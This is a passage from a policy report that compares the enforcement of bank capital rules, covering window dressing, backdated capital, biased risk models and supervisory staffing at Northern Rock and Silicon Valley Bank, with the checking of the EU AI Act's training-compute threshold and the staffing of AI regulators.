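The main problem was that when borrowers stop paying, a bank's capital doesn't fall until the bank records a loss, and by then the bank may be beyond recovery. The inspectors general looked at 108 failed banks that had gone through the process and found that 20 had dropped straight from adequately capitalised or better to critically undercapitalised. The milder restrictions, which were meant to give such banks time to recover, never applied to those 20.

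Bank examiners usually saw problems well before the fixed rule required action. GAO reviewed 252 failed banks and found that 82.5 per cent had been on a supervisor's watch list within two years of failing. The median time between listing and failure was 631 days. But among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, about 28 per cent faced no enforcement action until their last 90 days, compared with about 8 per cent for later failures. Supervisors who were free to act early often waited even though they had good information, while the fixed rule made them act promptly on an out-of-date figure.

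One remedy would be to add a second measure that changes earlier. GAO found that the share of overdue and doubtful loans in a bank's assets was a good candidate. A rise of one standard deviation in that share raised the estimated chance of failure within a year from about 2.8 to 7.8 per cent. The 1991 law had called for numerical standards on loan quality and earnings, but Congress dropped that requirement in 1994 after complaints about the burden on banks, and supervisors issued general guidelines instead. According to the inspectors general, only one of the four federal agencies used its powers under the guidelines more than rarely during the crisis, and it used them with 21 banks. The others said they had more flexible tools that worked as well.

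### Whether the reported figure is true

A bank calculates its own capital ratio, and the result depends on how it values its loans. Between 2008 and November 2010, half of the FDIC-supervised banks with the worst supervisory rating had to make material corrections to their quarterly reports, as did 43 per cent of those with the second-worst. The corrections generally lowered reported capital, and most followed an examination. Dividing capital by assets is easy, but at troubled banks, which are the ones a limit is meant for, trained examiners had to read through the loan files and decide which borrowers would not pay.

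Officials can also help a bank to misreport. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009) covers six thrifts (savings banks) supervised by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Each counted new capital in a quarter that had ended before the money arrived. The best known, IndyMac, received money from its parent company on 9 May 2008 and reported it as if it had arrived by 31 March. According to *Audit finds OTS helped banks cook their books*, a Risk.net article, the sum was $18 million, and without it IndyMac would have fallen below the 10 per cent line for a well-capitalised bank. It would then have needed a waiver to take brokered deposits. The OTS's regional director approved the backdating, and IndyMac failed two months later.

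At a second thrift, a senior OTS official ordered the backdating. At a third, OTS objected beforehand but let the false figure stand. OTS made only one of the six thrifts reverse the entry. Prompt corrective action was supposed to remove supervisors' discretion to be lenient, but it did so only when they were strict about the figures it relied on.

### Banks that shrink for a day

A firm that knows when the regulator will measure a figure can adjust it for that date, so even a truthful figure can mislead. Supervisors call this window dressing, and the leverage ratio is especially vulnerable to it because a bank can change its total assets quickly.

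The usual way for a bank to raise its reported leverage ratio is to repay repos, which are short-term loans secured on bonds or other securities, before the quarter ends. A bank that borrows through a repo receives cash and keeps the securities on its books, so its total assets grow. Suppose a bank has €3 billion of capital and €105 billion of assets, giving a leverage ratio of 2.86 per cent, just under the minimum. If it repays €10 billion of repos before the quarter ends, it reports €95 billion of assets and a ratio of 3.16 per cent, and it can borrow the money again the morning after the quarter ends.

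In *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, Bassi, Behn and colleagues examined the daily repo business of 36 large euro-area banks from September 2016 to June 2021. The banks cut their repo volumes by about 12.5 per cent (€66 billion) before the end of a quarter and by up to 25 per cent (€132 billion) before the end of a year.

The timing is good evidence that banks do this deliberately. Two-week repos started to fall ten or eleven trading days before the reporting date, one-week repos five or six days before it, and overnight repos only in the last two days. Each type fell just early enough for the loans to be off the banks' books on the reporting date. Banks with low leverage ratios cut the most, while a bank's risk-weighted ratio made no difference. Not every year-end dip is window dressing, since demand for these loans may also fall. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on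 bank ‘window dressing’* describes research in which the international committee of bank supervisors attributed around half of the year-end contractions among the largest banks to window dressing.

The effect of window dressing can be large compared with the limit. *Closing the blinds on banks' window dressing* (2024), a European Central Bank blog post, compares banks' leverage ratios at the end of a quarter with their averages over the quarter. The two differ by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points in several cases and by 0.9 in one, and the minimum ratio is 3%.

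Regulators can limit window dressing around reporting dates. American supervisors divide capital by average assets, so a single day matters much less. Consistent with this, World Finance's *Foreign banks engaged in window dressing* reports that non-American banks with relatively low capital ratios withdrew about $170 billion from an American repo market before each quarter-end. The EU now also makes large banks report quarterly averages and daily repo figures. Haldane and Madouros recount an older solution, introduced in 1869, which required American banks to report on surprise dates. None of these remedies needs many people to run, although someone had to notice the problem first. The ECB also uses its discretion. In December 2023 it imposed extra capital requirements on several banks, partly because their ratios swung sharply around reporting dates.

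### Estimating training compute

Colliard and Georg (2020), in *Measuring Regulatory Complexity*, treat a regulation as an algorithm, a list of steps that turns facts about a bank into a decision. Like Diver, they distinguish complexity from length, because a short regulation can rely on broad concepts. "Total assets" is one such concept, though accountants have had a long time to settle what it covers. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations depends on a newer one, the total computation used to train a model.

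Developers usually estimate this. For most language models the standard approximation is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴, operations, which is 10 per cent below the threshold of 10²⁵. With 17 trillion tokens, the estimate would be 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold.

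The formula should count only the parameters that are active for each token, because many recent models pass each token through only part of the network. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A checker who used the full trillion would get a figure twenty times as high and wrongly conclude that the model was far over the threshold.

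A second method starts from the hardware:

Training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved

If 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second run for 30 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they perform about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations in total. At 35 per cent, the total is 9.1 × 10²⁴. Whether the model crosses the 10²⁵ threshold therefore depends on a utilisation figure that only the developer has measured. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept either method and ask for an estimate accurate to within 30 per cent, so an honest developer near the threshold could end up on either side of it.

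### Notifying, contesting and designating

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Under the guidelines, developers should make their estimate before a large training run starts, since they plan the model's size and the amount of data in advance. The AI Office can therefore hear about a model months before anyone can use it.

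Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption that the model poses systemic risk. With its notification, the developer can submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that this model is an exception. If the Commission rejects them, the extra duties apply. An official deciding such a case has to do more than compare two numbers. For instance, a developer might argue that its model is large but can only process weather data, and the official would have to judge whether that is true and whether it matters.

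The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel. The criteria include the model's size, its training data, its benchmark results and how many people and businesses use it. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months. Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act. All of these disputes therefore go to the same small group of specialists.

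This makes the EU's threshold less blunt than the American capital rule. A bank with a leverage ratio of 3.9 per cent can't avoid the undercapitalised category by arguing that its loans are unusually safe. The EU's arrangement should lead to fewer mistakes about which models are dangerous, but a regulator short of experts would struggle to run the exceptions well and might rely on the number alone.

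### Who checks the compute figure

The developer supplies the figure, and the AI Office would check it. The Act does not provide for routine measurement of training runs, but it requires developers to keep technical documentation covering the computing resources used, the training time, the number of parameters and the energy consumed, and to hand this over on request.

With these documents an official can compare the two estimates. If the developer reports 6 × 10²⁴ operations based on parameters and tokens, but its records show enough chip time for 3 × 10²⁵, the developer needs to explain the difference. There may be an innocent explanation, because developers run many small experiments and sometimes abandon a large run halfway, and not all of that work contributes to the final model. To check this, the official would need training logs and records of which jobs ran on which chips, and the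 expertise to understand them. Bills from a cloud provider are useful because they come from another company, but a developer that owns its data centres has no such bills.

Checking is most worthwhile for models near the threshold. A developer whose model is at ten times the threshold can't plausibly get under it by rounding and has little reason to dispute the figure. The AI Office could accept most reports from the largest developers and have its engineers focus on models reported at, say, between a third of the threshold and the threshold itself. Unreported models are harder to find because officials have to estimate their compute from whatever the developer has published about the model's size and data.

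### Training that the formula misses

The formula works best for pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text, but developers now do a lot of work after that stage. According to a recital to the AI Act (part of its explanatory preamble), the total should include activities meant to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. This principle is clear enough but complicated to apply.

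In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and the developer trains it on the attempts that score well. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model above, which used 9 × 10²⁴ operations in pre-training, then writes 5 trillion tokens of attempts. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 10²⁴ operations. Training the model on a tenth of the attempts adds another 3 × 10²³. The total is now 1.03 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold even without counting any second model that the developer used to score the attempts. Someone who applied the formula only to the pre-training data would miss this.

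A company may fine-tune another developer's model, which means training the finished model further, often for a particular purpose. The Commission's guidelines suggest treating that company as the provider of a new model if its fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. To apply this test, the company needs the original developer's figure for computing power, which may not be public.

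Distillation causes the most trouble for a compute count. A developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Suppose the small model has 20 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A large model with 500 billion active parameters generated a trillion of those tokens, which took another 10²⁴. The total is about a fifth of the threshold. But if training the large model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations and officials included those too, the total would be more than five times the threshold. Including them would bring many small models under the rule, some of them harmless, but excluding them would miss some capable ones.

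The count also does not cover what happens after release. A model can do better without further training if it gets more computing time to work on each question. For such cases, the Commission would have to rely on its power to designate models and on people who can tell when to use it.

### Other simple duties, from easiest to hardest to check

Some other duties proposed for AI developers are easier to check than a compute threshold. How easy a duty is to check depends mostly on whether the official can get the evidence without relying on the developer. The table starts with the duties that are most mechanical to check.

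| Duty | Mechanical check | What takes judgement or investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a document | Look for it on the developer's website | Whether it is complete and whether any redactions are justified |
| Hold an audit certificate | Confirm with the issuer that it is valid and covers this model | Whether the auditor did a good job |
| Label AI-generated output | Generate samples and run a detector | Whether the label survives editing, and whether a better one was feasible |
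| Report incidents by a deadline | Compare two dates | Whether there were incidents that the developer did not report, and when it learned of them |
| Stay under a cap on training compute | Compare the reported figure with the cap | Whether the figure is right and includes everything it should |

A regulator can check an audit certificate almost as easily as a published document, but only because the auditor has done the hard work. A regulator that accepts certificates without ever checking the underlying audits needs fewer staff, but it can't tell how much risk it is taking by relying on them.

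Enforcing a labelling rule is more technical but still manageable, because an official can use the product like any customer. Software could test thousands of images a day. The AI Act requires machine-readable marks that are effective and robust "as far as this is technically feasible", so the regulator needs an engineer to judge compliance. It would not need one if the Act simply required a specified mark.

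Enforcing an incident-reporting deadline takes more than checking dates. A report that arrives on day 20 clearly breaches a 15-day limit, provided that everyone agrees when the developer learned of the incident. The more serious failure is not reporting at all, and officials have to learn of that from users, employees, journalists or other companies. A regulator that punished only late reports might encourage silence, since a developer that had missed the deadline would be safer not reporting.

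A cap on training compute ranks last for ease of enforcement because the evidence is inside the company, which has a strong reason to hide it. A developer that understates its compute avoids some paperwork and testing under the EU's trigger, but under a cap it gets to build a model that would otherwise be illegal. A cap does have one advantage over a leverage ratio, which a bank can improve temporarily by repaying its repos on the last day of the quarter. A developer can't undo operations it has already performed, so it can't lower its total for a reporting date. It would more likely leave compute out of the total, by distilling from another company's model or presenting one long training run as two projects.

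### What stays expert work

Someone has to choose the threshold. GAO describes the difficulty in bank supervision, where a trigger that is too sensitive imposes costs on healthy firms and one that is not sensitive enough misses firms in trouble. Bank supervisors could look back at hundreds of failures to see where a threshold would have helped. Nobody has a comparable record of AI disasters, so experts setting a compute threshold have to reason from what current models can do and guess how that will change.

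The number also needs revising. When GAO reported in 2011, the American capital thresholds had not changed since 1992, and 17 of the 29 specialists it surveyed thought that raising all of them would make the system more effective. A simple limit can also discourage safe activities. Because a leverage ratio ignores risk, a bank needs as much capital for safe business as for risky business, and safe business usually earns less. In November 2025 three American agencies changed the leverage standard for the largest banks, partly to stop discouraging low-risk activities such as dealing in government bonds, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Prudential regulators finalize rule modifying enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards* (2025).

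A compute threshold will probably go out of date faster. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach a given ability, so more capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips put more developers above it. The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law, but its staff have to track both trends and say when the number no longer makes sense.

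Catching avoidance may be the hardest job to staff, because the routine check does not cover it. Bassi and colleagues could measure window dressing because they had a confidential record of individual transactions and knew how to analyse it. Investigators from another agency discovered the backdating at IndyMac only after the bank had failed, when they went through the auditor's working papers. The Treasury Office of Inspector General found that OTS staff did not routinely look for such transactions.

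The equivalent in AI would be to look across developers for odd patterns, such as several models reported just under the threshold, or a small model that performs far better than its reported compute would suggest. This takes people who have trained models themselves and know how training uses compute. A handful could probably cover the whole industry, since not every filing needs one of them.

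## What happened when bank supervisors had too much to review

Bank supervisors have had to enforce simple capital limits, administer a growing body of detailed rules and, since 1996, judge risk models that banks design for themselves. They have repeatedly been short of staff. Official reviews of failed banks, and a few studies comparing closely supervised banks with others, give a fair idea of what happened as a result. People still disagree about how much of it more staff would have prevented.

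### How rules, returns and staff grew

The Basel rules grew from 347 pages in 2004 to 616 pages with Basel III in 2010. Haldane and Madouros compare this with the growth in the data banks report and in the number of bank supervisors.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Basel rules | 30 pages (1988) | 616 pages (2010) |
| A British bank's regulatory return | About 150 entries (1974) | More than 7,500 cells (2012) |
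| British financial regulators | One per 11,000 finance workers (1980) | One per 300 (2011) |
| American regulators | One per three banks (1935) | Three per bank (2012) |
| Calculations behind a large bank's capital ratio | Fewer than ten (a generation earlier) | Several million (2012) |

On these figures, the number of British bank supervisors roughly kept up with the paperwork. It rose almost forty-fold from fewer than 80 in 1979, while the number of cells in a return rose fifty-fold. But the number of calculations behind a large bank's capital ratio grew by a factor of hundreds of thousands, which no plausible amount of hiring could match. Many of the inputs to those calculations are estimates, which banks typically base on 20 to 30 years of data for loans and often less than five years for market prices.

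The American ratio is harder to interpret. The number of regulators rose roughly fourfold, from about 4,500 to 18,500, but the number per bank rose ninefold because the number of banks fell by more than half. The average bank is now much bigger and more complicated, so three regulators per bank may be more stretched than the ratio suggests. The count also includes the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose work mostly concerns securities markets. Neither country's ratio distinguishes staff who can judge a risk model from staff who check that banks have filed their returns.

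Haldane and Madouros observe that none of these regulators foresaw the financial crisis. A large staff therefore does not guarantee success, but the extra staff may still have helped, since nobody knows how many more banks would have failed without them.

*Regulatory complexity and the quest for robust regulation* (Gai, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) calls page counts a rough first indicator of complexity. A long text can be easier to apply than a short one, as Diver's pilot rules showed. At the conference where Haldane presented the speech, James McAndrews of the New York Fed asked whether handling 7,500 pieces of data might now cost much less than it used to. Collecting the data and checking the arithmetic surely do cost much less, but the cost of deciding whether a bank's estimate is reasonable has not fallen nearly as much.

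Gai and colleagues also argue that overburdened supervisors may end up checking only for compliance, because a missing form is quick to find and easy to prove, and may stop making their own assessments of whether a bank could survive a shock. Meanwhile, the completed forms give everyone the impression that the system is under control. They support this argument with earlier writing on the crisis but do not measure how often this happens.

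### Discretion as an unwritten rule

Haldane and Madouros accept that shorter rules rely on experienced supervisors who know which few signs to look for. Several people in the audience objected to this part of the argument. According to *General Discussion*, the Kansas City Fed's transcript of the session, Patrick Honohan, then governor of Ireland's central bank, agreed with the general direction of the speech. But he said that a supervisor who uses great discretion is applying an "incredibly complex set of rules" that nobody has written down. He saw an advantage in this, since banks can't game rules they have never read.

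If Honohan is right, a government that shortens its rulebook does not necessarily reduce the work. It replaces written rules, which any new employee can read, with the knowledge of experienced staff, who may resign. Such a regime could work very well with ten excellent supervisors and deteriorate quickly if four of them left.

The economist Adam Posen objected to giving supervisors more room for judgement, because he thought the whole point of simple rules was to constrain them. He said that other complicated industries, such as drug development and aircraft safety, manage with relatively simple rules and relatively non-expert supervisors. The drug example is doubtful, because America's drug regulator employs many doctors and statisticians to judge the results of clinical trials. Haldane conceded in his reply that he did not yet know what the simpler rules would look like.

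### What it took to review banks' own models

The best evidence on the resources needed to review firms' own models comes from the euro area. In 2014, the ECB took over supervision of the area's largest banks, along with many risk models that national authorities had already approved. Banks use these models to calculate their risk-weighted assets (their assets, each scaled up or down for its riskiness), which determine how much capital they need. From early 2016 to the spring of 2021, the ECB examined whether the models were reliable and whether different banks' results were comparable. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes the project.

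Preparation took more than a year. Experts from the ECB and the national authorities wrote a guide to how they interpreted the law, devised common inspection methods and standard data requests, and chose which models to examine. They could cover nearly all the models for market risk and for the risk that a trading partner defaults. There were too many models of ordinary lending risk to do the same, so they picked the largest and the most suspect. These accounted for 66 per cent of the lending in scope.

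The inspections ran from the spring of 2017 to the end of 2019. At each bank, a team tested the model, interviewed the people who worked with it and drafted a report. Other experts then compared the draft with the common method and with reports on other banks, so that similar faults would get similar treatment. The bank commented on the result, and the ECB then issued a binding decision.

| | Result |
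|---|---|
| On-site investigations | 200, at 65 banks |
| Faults found | More than 5,800, about 30% of them severe |
| Binding decisions issued or in preparation | 253, of which 74% restricted or modified the use of a model |
| Change in risk-weighted assets under the models examined | Up 12%, or about €275 billion |

The inspectors found nearly 30 faults per investigation. At a minimum capital requirement of 8 per cent, an extra €275 billion of risk-weighted assets requires another €22 billion of capital. The banks' main capital ratio fell by an average of 0.71 percentage points.

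A supervisor had approved almost all of these models before the project started, so the 12 per cent partly reflects what earlier reviews had let through. It also includes the effect of model changes that the ECB approved during the project. The ECB attributes some of the faults to national authorities having read the same law differently, or to a lack of clear guidance. It concluded that the banks could keep using their models, subject to the restrictions.

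The wording of a law may affect what supervisors tell banks to fix. In its decisions, the ECB often told banks to document, analyse and justify their approach better where the law had left them free to design it. Where the law was more prescriptive, for instance on how to calculate a default rate, the ECB was more likely to tell a bank to change the calculation. A bank told to justify its approach better produces another document that somebody has to review, while a corrected calculation can change the bank's capital requirement directly.

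Even before the project, the supervisors lacked the staff to handle banks' routine requests to approve new or altered models. They completed the 200 investigations by hiring, moving inspectors over from other kinds of inspection, and making consultants part of the teams. The consultants' firms often want to work for the same banks, so their contracts required separate teams and a cooling-off period before related work. The ECB also combined 81 of the 200 investigations with reviews of changes that the banks had requested anyway.

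When the project ended, the shortage got worse. A bank that corrects a model may need its supervisor to approve the new version, so the thousands of faults led to a wave of new requests. New European rules on lending models led to another wave at the same time. The ECB planned to add staff, but also to reduce the demand for full inspections by setting stricter priorities, reviewing less important models more lightly, and encouraging banks to use fewer models. An AI regulator that finds serious faults in model reports should expect a similar increase in work, because it will have to review the revised reports too.

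### Risk estimates that were too low

The ECB's figures don't show whether the banks' mistakes were honest. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested this with German data on individual loans. From 2007, German banks could use their own models to set the capital required for loans, but only after supervisors had approved the model for each group of loans. The approvals came gradually, so for several years the same bank used its own estimates to set the capital required for some loans but not for others.

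The researchers looked at firms that had each borrowed from two such banks. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default within a year. A lower estimate reduced one bank's capital requirement, but the other bank was still waiting for approval and gained nothing from a low figure. The two banks' estimates for the same firm in the same year should have been similar on average, but the ones that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower.

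So if the bank without an incentive put a firm's chance of default at 1 per cent, the bank with an incentive would typically have reported between 0.71 and 0.78 per cent. Behn and colleagues calculate that this lowered the capital requirement for a typical loan by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. By a rougher calculation, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76 per cent) more capital for these loans if they had used actual default rates instead of their estimates.

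Several other results suggest that the banks knew their risk estimates were too low, or at least that the incentive to save capital shaped their models. They charged higher interest on the loans with the suspiciously low estimates. The gap was largest for the safest-looking firms, where a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital, and reported risks were lower at banks that were short of capital. The underestimates were worse among loans made after the reform, so banks did not simply lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a model was approved. The researchers accept that other explanations are possible, and they do not weigh the harm against benefits such as extra lending. Lending grew by about 9 per cent at the banks that adopted the models relative to those that did not.

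Supervisors had delayed approving these models until they felt comfortable with them, but they could still miss the problem. Among 1,000 borrowers with a true default risk of 1 per cent, about ten will default in a year, and a bank that reports 0.75 per cent is predicting seven or eight. Chance alone can easily move the total by three in either direction, and a recession can move it much further. An official who examines one bank's model for one year is unlikely to be able to tell whether the estimate was biased or the bank was unlucky. The largest banks often had more than 100 such models, with thousands of parameters.

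The researchers didn't compare well-staffed supervisors with badly staffed ones, so their results can't be used to estimate what additional inspectors would have achieved. The results do show that a few people can find a bias that inspections missed if they can compare what several banks report about the same borrower. An AI regulator would have fewer opportunities to make such comparisons, since two developers rarely report on the same model.

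### Northern Rock

Northern Rock, Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender, had paid for rapid growth with short-term borrowing from other financial firms, and relied much less than its rivals on savers' deposits. That borrowing dried up in August 2007, savers rushed to withdraw their money in September, and the government nationalised the bank in February 2008. Its supervisor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), asked its internal auditors to review how it had supervised the bank since January 2005.

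According to the auditors' findings reported in *The blame game* (Moore, 2008), the FSA held eight regular supervisory meetings with Northern Rock over more than two and a half years, compared with an average of 43 for the five largest retail banks. There were none in 2005 and one in 2006. Of the eight, five took place on a single day and two were by telephone. Until June 2006 the responsible department dealt mainly with insurance companies, and the team that then took over had one other major firm, an insurer. Three successive heads of department were responsible for Northern Rock, none of whom had met the bank since January 2005, according to the Birmingham Post. The Risk.net article *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* adds that staff kept no record of key meetings.

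The auditors concluded that too few people worked on the bank. A parliamentary committee had already reached much the same view, saying that the FSA "did not allocate sufficient resources or time" (quoted in Central Banking's *Lessons of Northern Rock*). But the Birmingham Post reports that the FSA had cut its supervisory staff by only 5 per cent over two years, to pay for better-quality recruits. The bank had eight meetings while others averaged 43 because the FSA had put its people elsewhere, since a 5 per cent cut is too small to explain that gap.

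About 18 months before the run on Northern Rock, an FSA risk panel decided that the bank needed only the lightest supervision and lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). A supervisor that can't look closely at every firm has to rank them, and ranking them well takes some of the same analysis as supervising them. The FSA did not require its teams to give these panels any developed financial analysis, so the panel couldn't see from its papers how far Northern Rock's funding differed from that of other mortgage lenders. A shortage of staff can therefore do harm out of proportion to its size, because a supervisor that saves a few weeks of analysis on each firm can end up neglecting one that needs close attention.

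Some senior British bankers did not accept the auditors' account. *UK Financial Services Authority Admits Failings Re Northern Rock* (2008), a cable from the US Embassy in London, describes a meeting with them two days after the FSA published the findings. They thought the FSA had overdone its apology, and that its new chief executive was using the report to justify a reorganisation and a bigger budget. They also thought the FSA's system should have moved Northern Rock up the risk scale as its mortgage book grew, and that its failure to do so was a fault of the system and not just of staffing. In the blog post *FSA Review of Northern Rock Supervision*, the finance professor Varma points out that anyone can criticise supervision with hindsight. The FSA itself said that acceptable supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome.

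It nevertheless decided to recruit about 100 more people and set a minimum number of staff for each of the most important firms. It also expanded its department of risk specialists and promised that senior managers would be more involved, according to the press release that Mondo Visione republished. The staffing minimum is the most interesting measure because it is a blunt rule the regulator imposed on itself. It stops a manager from assigning hardly anyone to an important bank because of a poor risk assessment.

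### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

Two American banks failed within days of each other in March 2023, after depositors withdrew huge sums. Unlike the FSA at Northern Rock, the banks' supervisors had been in regular contact with them and had recorded many of their faults.

The Federal Reserve published its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* the following month. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, meaning faults that supervisors had told it to fix but it had not yet fixed. That was about three times the average for similar banks. According to the review, the assets of the American banking industry grew by 37 per cent between 2016 and 2022, while the Fed's supervisory headcount fell by 3 per cent.

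Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size in two years, to more than $200 billion of assets at the end of 2021. As it grew, the Fed moved it from the group that supervises regional banks to the one for large banks, where a new team had to get to know it. The team lowered the bank's governance rating in the summer of 2022 and started to prepare an enforcement agreement, but had not finished it when the bank failed about seven months later. The Fed was also planning to lower the bank's rating for managing interest-rate risk, the risk that brought it down.

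The staff shortage was clearer at Signature Bank in New York. In *FDIC's Supervision of Signature Bank* (2023), the FDIC blamed the bank's failure mainly on poor management but also criticised itself. Since 2020, an average of about 40 per cent of the large-bank supervision positions in its New York region had been vacant or filled by temporary staff. The shortage affected the quality and timeliness of examinations, and the bank's directors often received the results late. Some of the FDIC's recommendations on preparing for a sudden loss of deposits had been unresolved for years.

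When supervisors send their results late, a bank can hardly be expected to act on criticism it hasn't yet received, and supervisors are reluctant to punish it for ignoring a letter that arrived last month. If the bank is growing fast, the letter may also describe an outdated balance sheet.

### Whether more supervision changes what banks do

Reviews of bank failures are limited as evidence because auditors who look for vacancies at a failed bank's supervisor will often find some, and nobody commissions a similar review for the banks that survived. A few economists have avoided this problem by studying cases in which the amount of supervision changed for reasons unrelated to how risky the banks were.

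In 1983, during the savings and loan crisis, the federal body that supervised thrifts in Texas, Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and New Mexico moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff chose not to move, and examinations became much rarer until the office rebuilt its workforce. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) compared thrifts in those states with thrifts elsewhere, before and after the move. With fewer examiners, the thrifts in those states took more risks, and they later failed more often and at greater cost to the public.

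The comparison is persuasive because the office did not lose its staff because of anything the thrifts had done. But the district included Texas, where a fall in oil prices did a lot of damage in the same decade, so the strength of the evidence depends heavily on how well the researchers separated the effect of oil prices from the effect of losing staff. The loss of staff was also extreme, so the comparison is good evidence that having hardly any examiners is dangerous, but weaker evidence about smaller cuts, such as from 100 examiners to 90.

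*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, examines smaller differences in supervisory attention. They found that the largest banks in each of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts receive more of supervisors' time than their size and riskiness would predict. For example, a bank with $20 billion of assets might be one of the biggest in a district with few large banks, but not in New York. The researchers matched these top-ranked banks with similar ones that ranked lower in their own districts. The banks that received more attention held safer loans, had steadier results and were hurt less by industry downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn less.

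So extra hours seem to help even where supervision is already routine. The main doubt is whether the matched banks are alike. A bank that dominates its region may behave more cautiously for reasons unrelated to its supervisor.

In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022) built a mathematical model of how supervisors divide limited hours among banks and fitted it to records of the hours Fed supervisors worked. They too found that supervision reduces risk. They also found large economies of scale, meaning that a bank twice the size of another needs less than twice the hours. After 2008 the Fed moved hours towards the largest banks, and the researchers estimate that this raised the average risk across all banks because the smaller ones lost attention. The Fed might still have been right to do it, since the failure of a very large bank does much more damage.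 These estimates depend more on assumptions than those of the other two studies, because the researchers had to infer what supervisors were trying to achieve from how they spent their time.

### Whether staff numbers were the constraint

Many people who have studied these failures think that the supervisors had enough information but lacked the will to use it. Their best example is Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors had 31 open findings. The Fed's own review partly supports this view. It found that supervisors did too little to make the bank fix the problems they had identified, but also that they had not fully appreciated how vulnerable it was. Staff described pressure in the preceding years to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. American supervisors had also been slow to act on some of the banks that failed after 2007.

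More examiners alone would not have solved the problem. A larger team under the same instructions might have issued Silicon Valley Bank 40 findings instead of 31, and the bank might have left those open too.

But reluctance to act and a shortage of staff are hard to separate. If managers demand more evidence before they will act, staff need more hours to gather it. An agency with many vacancies also tends to lack people experienced enough to tell a director that the bank's model is wrong. Every open finding takes up time too, because someone has to check whether the bank has dealt with it. A team with 31 open findings may have little time left to examine whether the bank could survive a run.

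The evidence suggests that staff numbers affect how much risk banks take in ordinary times and how soon supervisors notice a problem. They have less influence on whether supervisors then act, which depends more on the agency's leaders and the law. Northern Rock fits the pattern of too few staff, and Silicon Valley Bank fits the pattern of supervisors finding problems but doing too little about them. Signature Bank seems to have suffered from both.

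### The American staff cuts of 2025 and 2026

American regulators have since reduced their staff further. In January 2025, after the new administration froze federal hiring, the FDIC withdrew job offers to more than 200 people, many of them trainee examiners. That April it told employees it planned to cut its workforce by about 20 per cent, or some 1,250 people, partly by paying staff to leave. The cuts were part of a government-wide drive to reduce the number of federal employees, so they were not based on an estimate of how much work bank supervision takes.

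The Federal Reserve, which sets its own budget, gave reasons for cutting staff that had more to do with supervision. In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, told staff that the supervision and regulation division in Washington would shrink by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026, from nearly 500 positions to about 350. She expected the reduction to come mostly from retirements, ordinary departures and voluntary incentives, and said the division would have fewer layers of management. Most of the Fed's examiners work for its twelve regional banks, not this division, so the cut falls mainly on the people who set policy and oversee the examiners.

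Bowman also changed what examiners should look for. Under principles the Fed published in November 2025, they are to concentrate on material financial risks and pay less attention to procedures and documentation. She had argued that supervisors spent too much time on these, and that at Silicon Valley Bank this had distracted them from the basic risks. If so, a smaller staff with less to review could do better than a larger one. But judging which risks are material takes more expertise than checking documentation. Agencies that rely on voluntary departures can't easily choose who leaves, and the people with the most valuable skills often have the best offers elsewhere.

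## How many people AI regulators and safety institutes have

The three main public bodies that examine advanced AI models in Europe, Britain and the United States have a few hundred employees between them. By comparison, the United States alone has thousands of bank supervisors, even after the recent cuts. Of the three AI bodies, only the EU's AI Office can punish a developer. Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, are AI safety institutes. These are government bodies that test advanced models, usually without any power over the companies that make them.

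| Body | Staff | Technical staff | Budget | Legal powers | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | About 145 (August 2026) | 27 technology specialists hired in 2024 | €46.5 million (2025 report) | Can demand documents and model access, order changes and impose fines | All providers of general-purpose AI models in the EU |
| Its safety unit | 36 to just over 40 (June and July 2026) | More than half | Part of the above | Works with the AI Office's powers | Those whose models pose systemic risk, probably 5 to 15 |
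| UK AI Security Institute | About 250 (August 2025) | More than 100 (July 2026) | £100 million at the start | None over developers | Those that agree to testing |
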